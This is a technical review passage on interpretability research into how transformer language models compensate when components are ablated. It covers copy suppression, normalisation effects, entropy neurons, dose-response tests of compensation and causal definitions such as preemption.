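Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small, though the evidence there is thinner. In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues' test of where a head attends identified two of the three heads with the most negative direct scores on the IOI task. They found weaker examples in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout and, unlike GPT-2, use separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Copy suppression therefore requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix. A retrained version of GPT-2 small contained a head that wrote less against the answer after the name movers were removed. But that head attended equally to both names on the clean run, so it probably works differently from L10H7.

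Some suppressing heads do not reduce the effect of ablating another component. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on a task where the model must also predict one name over a repeated one. In each model, the attention head that mattered most for suppression attended to the repeated name and lowered its logit. Lowering that logit favors the correct answer, so ablating the head makes the model worse. Whether a suppressing head adds to the gap between the two importance measures depends on which token it suppresses and whether it responds to the ablated component.

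Opposition between whole layers seems to be widespread. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared the directions in which layers write to the residual stream and found that in some models, but not all, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to write against the layer just before it. According to *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), Patrawala and colleagues found this pattern in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. If both outputs were equally long, the second layer would cancel about a fifth of the first layer's output.

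Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit, but they did not test this. *Closed Gates Leak* gives reason to doubt it. If a layer were correcting particular mistakes, it should damp the previous layer's actual output more than output from another token, but the study found that it damps the actual output less. In models whose MLP neurons have gates, the study traced the damping to neurons with closed gates. These neurons should contribute nothing, but common activation functions give their gates a slightly negative value.

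Like erasure, this general damping could still make an ablation score smaller than a direct score. But the similarity figures describe whole output vectors, and most of each vector may not affect the answer's logit. The opposition is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, whereas the suppressing heads and neurons described above mostly act near the end. We therefore can't use the figures to calculate how much of the gap between the two measures comes from damping.

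## How final normalisation separates the measures

The two scores can differ even when no later component responds to an ablation. Rushing and Nanda saw this in the last-layer heads of Pythia models, where only the final normalisation could compensate. The normalisation divides the whole residual stream by a scale that depends on the stream's length. Removing a head changes that length, so the normalisation divides everything that remains by a different scale.

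### The effect of a changed scale

Let $S$ be the scale on the clean run (written $\sigma^*$ in earlier formulas) and $S'$ the scale on the ablated run. Suppose a researcher replaces the output $c$ of a last-layer head with $a$, so the final stream changes from $r$ to $r' = r + a - c$. If $\ell = r \cdot u / S$ is the clean logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = (a - c)\cdot u / S$ the change in the head's direct effect, the new logit is

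$$\ell' = \frac{r' \cdot u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r \cdot u}{S} + \frac{(a-c)\cdot u}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\ell + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

Subtracting $\ell$ gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

In a model with LayerNorm, $\ell$ leaves out the constant term, which the scale does not affect.

For example, suppose the clean logit is 15, the head's direct loss is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the existing logit and increases the direct loss to 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets 58% of the expected loss because it applies to the entire logit, while the direct loss comes from a single head. If $S/S'$ were above about 1.034, removing this helpful head would raise the logit.

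The amount that normalisation restores is $(S/S' - 1)(\ell + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$, so its sign also depends on the sign of the remaining logit. In the earlier example with components A, B and C, removing A changed the difference between "Mary" and "John" from 2.4 to −1.2 at a fixed scale. The shorter stream magnified this to −2.8, so normalisation increased the damage. For a head in an earlier layer, the same expression gives the term $N_i$ of the accounting identity, provided $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ also includes the changes in later components' contributions.

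### Why ablation usually shortens the stream

Apart from LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, the scale is proportional to the length of the stream. Zeroing a last-layer head changes the squared length by

$$\lVert r - c \rVert^2 - \lVert r \rVert^2 = \lVert c \rVert^2 - 2\, r \cdot c$$

This is negative whenever $r \cdot c / \lVert c \rVert^2$ is greater than one half. Janiak and colleagues used this fraction, which they call the projection ratio, to measure how much of a head's output survives. Zeroing the head therefore reduces the stream's norm unless other components cancel more than half of what the head wrote.

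Resample ablation replaces a head's output with another output. If the two are equally long, the residual stream becomes shorter only if the original was better aligned with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because components' outputs are often correlated. They expect it especially on tokens where the head has a high direct effect, since other components are probably writing towards the same token.

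They tested this on L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. They ablated it on a million tokens of The Pile and kept the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. These percentages measure how often the scale fell on tokens selected to favour the effect, but not how far it fell.

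Zero ablation can change the scale a lot. Zeroing another last-layer head of Pythia-160M could shorten the stream by around 5%. If the logit started at 15 and the direct loss was 0.5, the logit would still rise by about 0.26 overall. Rushing and Nanda saw zero ablation raise the correct token's logit on some tokens where the ablated head had a positive direct effect. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one last-layer head changed the scale much more than the other ablation methods did, but for another head all three methods had similar effects.

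### Where the 30% estimate comes from

Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of compensation comes from normalisation. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest and calculated the total compensation. They then subtracted the changes in the direct contributions of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They divided this remainder by the head's clean direct effect and limited each result to between 0 and 100%. The averages were around 30% in many layers of most of the models.

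The figure is therefore a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper also describes it as a share of the compensation. The two shares can be very different. If normalisation restored 30% of a direct loss and later components restored another 30%, normalisation would account for half of the compensation.

Limiting the values also affects the average. Suppose normalisation restored 60% of the direct effect on half the tokens and added 60% to the loss on the other half. The true average would be zero, but replacing the negative values with zero would raise it to 30%. The upper limit lowers the average, since normalisation restored more than the whole direct effect on many tokens. Rushing and Nanda say that the figure is better read as evidence that the effect exists than as a precise measurement. They note that it may partly reflect normalisation outweighing the direct effect in 30%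 of cases.

### Smaller shares in later studies

Two studies from 2026 found that normalisation played a smaller part, but they measured different things.

| Study | Intervention | Output measured | Part due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling one head | Logit of the correct next token | About 30% of the head's direct effect, after limiting the values |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zeroing many heads in GPT-2 XL | Logit difference between two names | At most 0.21 logits |
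| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping the activations of one or two neurons between true and false statements | Change in a later neuron's effect on the gap between "true" and "false" | At most 4.5% of that change |

When Gupta and colleagues zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, normalisation supplied about 14% of the compensation. In their main comparison of six Pythia models, it restored between 1% and 15% of the direct loss, which was between 3% and 18% of the total compensation. These results differ from Rushing and Nanda's whichever denominator one uses. The formula suggests several reasons, but the explanations below are inferences, because none of these researchers repeated another group's measurement.

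The choice of output probably matters most. Rescaling multiplies every centred logit by the same factor, so it raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" together if both are positive. A logit difference includes only the increase in the gap between them. In Pythia-410M, the clean difference was about 4.3 logits and normalisation restored 0.12, which implies an average $S/S'$ of roughly 1.03. The same ratio would add about 0.4 to a single logit of 15. Similar changes in scale could therefore look more than three times as large in Rushing and Nanda's measurements.

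Differences in task and averaging may also contribute. Gupta and colleagues averaged over all their IOI prompts and let positive and negative values cancel. Rushing and Nanda set negative values to zero and selected tokens from ordinary text where the head's direct effect was high. This selection favours cases where ablation shortens the stream.

The intervention complicates the comparison. Zeroing heads should shorten the stream more than resampling them, which would make normalisation more important in Gupta and colleagues' results. But they also zeroed heads in earlier layers, and later components can restore some of the length by writing more in response. When they zeroed more than about 140 heads in GPT-2 XL, the normalisation term became slightly negative although the average logit difference was still positive. This probably means the stream had become longer than on the clean run.

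Ahmad and colleagues' result has a different explanation. They used 50 pairs of statements in each of three models to test whether a change in scale could explain how a later neuron's effect changed after their swap. A change in scale alone would multiply the neuron's own effect, which is usually much smaller than the whole logit.

The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. On true statements, it lowered the gap in favour of the correct answer by 2.86 on the clean run but raised it by 4.08 under the strongest intervention. The change in scale could explain only 0.315 of this 6.94 rise, and could not explain why the effect changed sign, because the scale is always positive. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling alone would have moved the neuron's effect in the opposite direction from the observed change.

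A swap also need not shorten the stream, because it replaces the neuron's output instead of removing it. In their stronger interventions, the researchers used replacement outputs that were larger than the originals and pointed the opposite way. For the Qwen neuron, the stream at the strongest setting was about 12% longer than on the clean run. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say that their result does not apply to deletion, where they expect the scale to fall and normalisation to play a real part. Their 4.5% limit is compatible with a much larger share in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

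### Entropy neurons

A change in scale can also make direct logit attribution underestimate a component's importance. Suppose a last-layer neuron writes in a direction that the unembedding barely reads. Its direct effect on every logit is close to zero, but its output still makes the stream longer. With $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = 0$, the formula for removing it becomes

$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell$$

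The neuron divides all the centred logits by the same factor, which makes the model less confident without changing the order of its predictions. If the neuron's output is at right angles to the rest of the stream and three-quarters as long, it lengthens the stream by 25%. A 4-logit lead for "Mary" over "John" then falls to 3.2, and the probability of "Mary", as a share of the two names' combined probability, falls from 98.2% to 96.1%.

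Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron in the last layer of a retrained GPT-2 medium that had the fifteenth-largest weights of any neuron in the model, but whose direct effect varied less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Large weights are penalised during training, so they suspected that the neuron had another function. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation scale rose sharply while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over next tokens, usually increased. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. Another neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, lowered both the scale and the entropy.

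Fixing a neuron at chosen values does not show what it does on normal text, so Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, replaced neurons' natural activations with their averages. They studied six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of web text. For each neuron, they measured the average size of the change in loss, once with the final normalisation scale free to respond (the total effect) and once with it frozen (the direct effect). The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

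In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues found that the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. In general, the more of a last-layer neuron's output lay there, the more of its effect came through the normalisation scale. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in models from the Pythia, Phi, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

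Whether an entropy neuron helps depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. One of the strongest in GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 in layer 11, slightly increased the loss when the model was correct but limited it when the model was confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes", the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy", which was not the next token, and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. Because such increases and decreases can cancel out, averaging the signed changes in loss could make an entropy neuron look less important than it is. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by averaging the absolute changes.

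The neuron had its largest reported effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one once. GPT-2 small became much more confident during the second copy because it could predict the repetition. When they capped the neuron's activation on the second copy at its average from the first, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model considerably less confident. Direct logit attribution would still assign this neuron almost no importance.

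Earlier heads can affect normalisation by the same route. When Stolfo and colleagues made the induction head L5H1 attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation fell substantially. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought it close to its level before the repetition. Removing an induction head could therefore indirectly reduce the residual stream's norm, by making an entropy neuron less active, and amplify the remaining logits. Rushing and Nanda would count this amplification as normalisation even though a later neuron caused it, and so would Gupta and colleagues. So their normalisation terms may include some active responses by the model, but neither study separates these from the mechanical effect of removing a head.

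Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, which removed the source of these effects. This raised the loss of GPT-2 XL by only 0.03. In the resulting models, direct logit attribution gives a component's exact direct effect without a frozen scale, and the entropy neurons are inactive. Later components can still respond to an ablation, so the two importance scores need not agree. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the components work, so scores from these models may not apply to the originals.

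## Whether compensation is a reaction to damage

When one component compensates for the ablation of another, it may have started to help because the other failed, as terms such as "self-repair" and "backup" suggest. Or it may have been responding to the other component's output all along, in which case ablation only reveals an existing dependence. Ahmad and colleagues argued for the second explanation in October 2026 and devised an experiment to test it.

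### Two accounts of the same measurements

On the reactive account, a component does little while another works normally and switches on when the other fails. On the standing account, the component always responds to the other's output, by opposing it or relying on it, and an ablation only changes that output.

An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it measures the later component only twice, once with the earlier signal intact and once without it. The accounts predict different results if a researcher weakens the signal gradually. The table gives invented contributions for a later component.

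| Strength of the earlier signal | Standing account | Reactive account |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

McGrath and colleagues described the effects they saw in Chinchilla 7B as approximately linear, which fits the standing account. But they compared prompts on which the ablated layer had different direct effects, rather than varying the signal on a single prompt.

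### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. They made each false statement from a true one by swapping in another answer of the same kind. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

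In each model, the researchers identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that strongly affect the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the opposite statement lowered the margin by 53% to 57%. They conclude that the core carries more than half of the total effect. However, changing the whole statement would reverse the margin, lowering it by 200%, so the core seems to transmit only a little over a quarter of the signal.

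They then varied the core's activation gradually. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt, $a'$ its activation on the opposite statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. The dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the neuron has its clean value. At 0, it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has its value from the opposite statement. Any replacement $v$ corresponds to some dose:

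$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

The usual types of ablation therefore also give doses, but not ones the researcher chooses. The table shows this for a neuron whose average activation over all statements is 4.5.

| Replacement | Dose if $a = 6$ and $a' = 2$ | Dose if $a = 4.4$ and $a' = 4.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the opposite statement | −1 | −1 |
| Average (4.5) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Zero | −2 | −21 |

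For the second pair, mean ablation makes the signal stronger than normal, and zero ablation reverses its sign and makes it many times larger. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or near −1 with about equal probability, so each draw either leaves the signal roughly unchanged or reverses it. Some of the variation between draws that earlier studies treated as noise may therefore be variation in dose.

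This scale works best for neurons because a neuron's activation is a single number. A head's output has many dimensions, so a replacement can differ from the original in ways one number does not capture. Ahmad and colleagues argue that each later component then receives its own dose, but their argument assumes that later components respond linearly.

### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues tested how later units respond to the dose. Most of these units are single neurons, and the rest are directions within the output of a head or MLP layer. To measure a unit's contribution, they set the core to a dose $\lambda$ and replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image dose. The resulting fall in the verdict margin is the contribution $E$, which is positive if the unit supports the correct verdict. They propose that

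$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, *own*, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict. The intercept can differ between true and false statements, but the slope $\gamma$ is the same for both. A unit with a negative slope, which the researchers call a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope passes on the core's signal and contributes less as that signal weakens.

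A counterweight opposes the core's signal but does not necessarily harm the prediction. For example, if own is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is −0.1, the unit still contributes 0.2 on the clean run, and it contributes 0.3 when the signal is gone.

The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions by running the models at ½ and −½. The held-out $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation at these two doses that the lines explained.

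| Model | Units tested | Reliable slope | Opposing | Reinforcing | Held-out $R^2$ | Rank correlation of slope size with weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | | |

One of the strongest counterweights is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes tokens such as "wrong". Its contribution, summed over the two statements of a pair, was −2.1 logits on the clean run and +1.1 logits when the core's values came from the opposite statement.

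The last column compares slopes with weight alignment, which measures how closely the core's output vector matches the vectors a later unit uses to read the stream, relative to random units in the same layer. Units better aligned with the core tended to have larger slopes, so the slopes seem to reflect connections in the model's weights. But alignment does not predict whether a unit opposes or reinforces the core, and it correlates about as strongly with the size of a unit's clean contribution as with its slope.

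### The same test on the IOI task

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. The opposite prompt was the same sentence with the names swapped. Of the ten heads they tested in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. These seven were the third name mover, the negative name mover L10H7, and five heads that they list as backup name movers. One of these five, L11H6, is not among the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified.

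L10H7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as large as the next, so most of the opposition on this task comes from this head, which McDougall and colleagues had already shown to suppress copied names. Among the backup name movers, L11H2 and L10H2 had the largest slopes. Their effects also grew most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers.

Of the other three heads, L10H1 and L10H6 hardly responded to the core. The negative name mover L11H10 responded along a curve, apparently because it also reads L10H7's output. When the researchers added L10H7 to the core, the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit to L11H10's response rose from 0.41 to 0.97. They made this change after seeing the exception, so it explains the result but the law did not predict it. The count of seven also depends on how they measured the contributions. With the convention they used for the true/false task, all ten heads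 had reliable slopes.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They acknowledge that the ratio of 52 opposing to 16 reinforcing units applies only to this selection. In Qwen, 6,310 units met the description, but the experiment covered 22, including six that the core cannot affect. The stated rule does not explain how the researchers chose those 22.

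The line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of the core's natural activations. Outside that range, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines past a dose of −1. Ordinary ablations often produce doses outside the range. On the IOI task, averaging the output of L9H6 did this for 40% of sentence pairs, so the law doesn't describe all the ablations it is meant to explain.

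Even within the range, the tests do not show that the relationship is linear. The two new doses lie between doses used for the fit, so any smooth curve might have predicted them. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, though the curvature was small. One Mistral neuron with a reliable slope had a held-out $R^2$ of −0.01, so its line predicted no better than its average. The fit also allows separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, Mistral's held-out $R^2$ would have been −0.41. If the researchers chose separate intercepts after seeing the results, the test was less strict than it appears.

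The measurement is also biased towards a straight line. It compares a unit's activation on two statements while the core moves equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, which can hide a threshold. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a false one. A later unit has zero activation while the core is above 4, and below that its activation is 4 minus the core's.

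| Dose | Core on true statement | Unit on true statement | Core on false statement | Unit on false statement | Difference between the unit's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| ½ | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

On the true statement, this unit switches on only after the signal is gone, but the difference in the last column, which determines the measured contribution, changes in a straight line. A threshold far from the midpoint would still produce a visible bend, so the results are evidence against some kinds of switch. They also suggest that the units respond to the core on ordinary inputs, as this unit does on false statements.

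Thirteen units had no reliable slope. Seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The lack of a reliable slope does not show that these units ignore the core. Two of them, both in Llama, behaved as the reactive account predicts. Their contributions stayed near zero for doses from 1 to −3, then reliably supported the correct verdict on both statements at −5. At that dose, though, their contributions were at most 0.03 logits, and the core's activations were far outside their natural range.

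The law also describes each unit separately and does not show how much of the total compensation these units provide. In Llama, when the core took its values from the opposite statement, the strongest counterweight's contribution rose by about 0.06 logits while the verdict margin fell by about 2. In Gemma, the contribution rose by about 1.6 and the margin fell by about 2.6. The tested units could therefore explain much of the compensation in Gemma and very little in Llama.

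The main results come from a single task with a one-word answer. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers plan to release their code with the final version.

### Whether a proportional response can be a backup

When a later component contributes more as an earlier one weakens, it limits the damage, whatever the shape of its response. Similarly, a standby generator that makes up a fixed share of any power shortfall is still a backup. A linear response is evidence against a mechanism that detects failure, but it does not rule out that the response has a protective function or that training favoured it for that reason.

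Whether a unit takes over a function also depends on its intercept. The strongest counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues present for each model has negative intercepts, so it still opposes the correct verdict when the core carries no signal. These neurons support the verdict only when the core pushes against it. Removing the core's signal only weakens their opposition, so calling this a takeover would be misleading. A backup name mover with a positive intercept and a negative slope would be different, because it would write towards the answer throughout, and more strongly once the name movers were gone.

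Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that doesn't respond to another's signal on the clean run and becomes active only after an ablation. The standing account is better supported for the units they tested, but it may not cover all compensation.

### Why models compensate at all

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but changed their minds when they found that the final normalisation compensates as a mathematical side effect. They suggest that many other cases of compensation may also be by-products of putting a model into a state that no input would produce. The same concern applies to the dose experiment, though less so when the core stays within its natural range.

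Models trained without dropout also compensate, so compensation does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues say their result disproves Wang and colleagues' dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still strengthen compensation in models that use it. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this directly.

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that a model should be robust to ablations it never experiences in use, since this robustness seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would act as a kind of "natural dropout" and favor models that can work without that component. They offer no evidence that components break in this way and say the idea needs more research. If the standing account is right, there is less to explain, because the compensating components are already in use on ordinary inputs and so waste no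 parameters.

They also mention that others have suggested superposition as an alternative, but they give no mechanism or evidence for it. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Later components might subtract the unwanted overlap from an earlier component's output. Ablating the earlier component would then remove the need for the subtraction, which would look like compensation.

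Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer and each layer acts to reduce its error. On this hypothesis, several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first one does it and writes a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. Ablating the first head leaves the job undone, so a later head does it. This would fit the standing account if later heads respond in proportion to the remaining error.

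Rushing and Nanda give three pieces of evidence:

- They added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads. For some heads, such as L21H1 in GPT-2 medium, this reduced the direct effect in proportion to the amount added, as if the head were reading a signal that its job was done. Other heads responded by writing more strongly, which the hypothesis does not predict.
- On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, so they have an ordinary use.
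- When the backup name movers received the stream that the name movers normally read, they began to copy names. As Rushing and Nanda point out, this is equivalent to zeroing every component in between, so it is another ablation result and provides little independent support.

There is also evidence against the hypothesis as a general account. Rushing and Nanda report, anecdotally, that other heads do not seem to compensate for previous-token and induction heads, and they suggest that some functions may be too basic or too complex for several heads to share. The IOI circuit also depends on specialised steps, such as those performed by the S-inhibition heads, that later layers do not simply repeat.

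Compensation probably originates in pretraining. In the dose experiment, Ahmad and colleagues found the same response in the pretrained versions of all four models. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the main opposing units restored 11% to 27% of the lost margin in the pretrained versions, compared with 6% to 11% after instruction tuning.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from damaged inputs. They trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The models often still predicted the right continuation. Their accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted, but after further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it didn't fall that far until 90% were. Models can thus be robust to damaged inputs without training on them, though such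 training can make them much more robust. Similarly, models may be able to compensate for ablation without training with dropout, though dropout may make them much better at it. The comparison is loose, however, because the intact numbers in a regular sequence can still determine the answer, and Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged inputs as a separate problem from compensation for a missing component.

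## Measuring a component that has a backup

If a model keeps its prediction after someone ablates a component, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether the component is unimportant or other components compensated for its loss. Importance measures score a component with a backup very differently because they quantify different things.

### One example under every measure

Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". Component B, in a later layer, adds nothing while A works and adds 2 when A is missing. No other component responds to either of them, the normalisation scale is fixed, and ablation replaces an output with zeros. Leaving out what the rest of the model adds, the logit has these values:

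| | B present | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 2 | 2 |
| A ablated | 2 | 0 |

The measures then give the following scores.

| Measure | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2 | 0 | How much did this component add to the logit on this run? |
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | How much would the logit fall if only this component were missing? |
| Ablation with the other already gone | 2 | 2 | How much does the logit depend on this component once the other has failed? |
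| Joint ablation | 2 for the pair | 2 for the pair | How much would the logit fall if both were missing? |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | What is this component's average effect over all orders of removal? |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. To calculate it for a model, remove the components one at a time, record how much the logit falls at each step, and average over every possible order. If A goes first, its removal costs nothing and B's costs 2. If B goes first, its removal costs nothing and A's costs 2. Each component therefore averages 1. For *n* components,

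$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\,y(P_i^{\pi}) - y(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})\,\Big]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before *i* in the order $\pi$, and $y(P)$ is the logit with the set $P$ ablated.

Unlike single-ablation scores, Shapley values always add up to the effect of removing every component on the list. But the equal split doesn't show that A made the whole contribution on the clean run. The split also depends on which components are on the list. With a second full backup, each of the three components would get 2/3, although A would still write the entire 2.

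Compensation in trained models is usually incomplete. If B restored only 1.4 of the 2 logits, single ablation would give A 0.6 and B 0, and the Shapley values would be 1.3 and 0.7. With full compensation, A and B are interchangeable in the table of logits, so no measure calculated from those four values can identify the backup. Direct logit attribution can identify it from what each component wrote on the clean run.

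### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call this structure preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause. The "but-for" test counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so it does not count her throw. Single ablation is a but-for test on a component, and it fails for A for the same reason.

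In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough. A model could have the same arrangement if a component C wrote 2 whenever at least one of two earlier components, D and E, was active. Ablating neither, either or both of D and E would give the same four logits as doing so with A and B. But the direct scores would differ, because D and E write nothing towards "Mary" themselves and C writes the full 2.

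Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a definition that handles preemption. The fact that a variable *X* had the value *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. *X* really had the value *x*, and the outcome really occurred.
2. For some other value of *X*, the outcome would not have occurred if a chosen set of other variables had kept the values they actually had.
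3. If *X* is a group of variables, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock would still shatter the bottle without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. Earlier versions of the definition also let other variables take values they did not actually have, and needed extra restrictions to rule out Billy's throw as a cause.

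To apply this to the model, suppose it answers "Mary" whenever the logit is at least 1. A wrote 2 and B wrote 0. If we set A's output to 0 and hold B's at 0, the logit is 0 and the model no longer answers "Mary", so A's output is a cause of the answer. B's output is not, since changing it from 0 to 2 would only raise the logit. This test is the same as measuring the direct effect.

Halpern's definition is broader than the direct effect, however, because it lets us choose which variables to hold fixed. If we hold none fixed, the test is an ordinary ablation, or but-for test, and Halpern proves that anything that passes it is an actual cause. Components that act only through others, like the S-inhibition heads in the IOI task, can qualify this way. No choice of fixed variables makes D or E a cause by itself, but setting both to zero, which is a joint ablation, removes the outcome. The pair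 is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause.

Freezing B puts the model in a state it never enters on this text, with both outputs at zero, because B always responds when A is missing. This matters little for a direct effect on the logits, because the model only sums the frozen outputs. The 2 is already A's term in the clean run, so a researcher can calculate it without freezing anything. It matters more when a later non-linear component processes the frozen outputs, since that component may receive a combination that no text produces. Ordinary ablation can have the same problem.

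Freezing can also mismeasure importance. Suppose a head writes 2, a later head erases it by writing −2, and a third head writes another 2. If we remove the first head and hold the eraser at −2, the logit falls from 2 to 0, so by Halpern's definition the first head is a cause of the answer "Mary". But if the eraser were free to respond, it would have nothing to erase, and the logit would stay at 2. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already concluded that causation involves more than the equations of a causal model, and added a theory of defaults. If defaults describe how components normally behave, we could discount a test in which the eraser has to cancel something no head wrote.

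### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

Mueller (2024) brought these problems to interpretability research in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, arguing that ablating components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In one example, two neurons each push a later neuron close to its maximum. The later neuron is only slightly more active with both than with one, so removing either has little effect. The two neurons can do different jobs. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, while both activate a neuron that predicts country names.

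Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case studies that accept missing a few components to keep the search manageable would keep missing the same kinds. It is unclear how common redundancy is. Researchers can prune or distil models without much loss, which suggests that it is common, but Mueller notes that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects often add, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

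Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and writes that simple ablation would find the primary component but not its backup. This is true only when the backup does not fully compensate for the primary component. In the example above, ablating A changes nothing, so ablating one component at a time would miss both.

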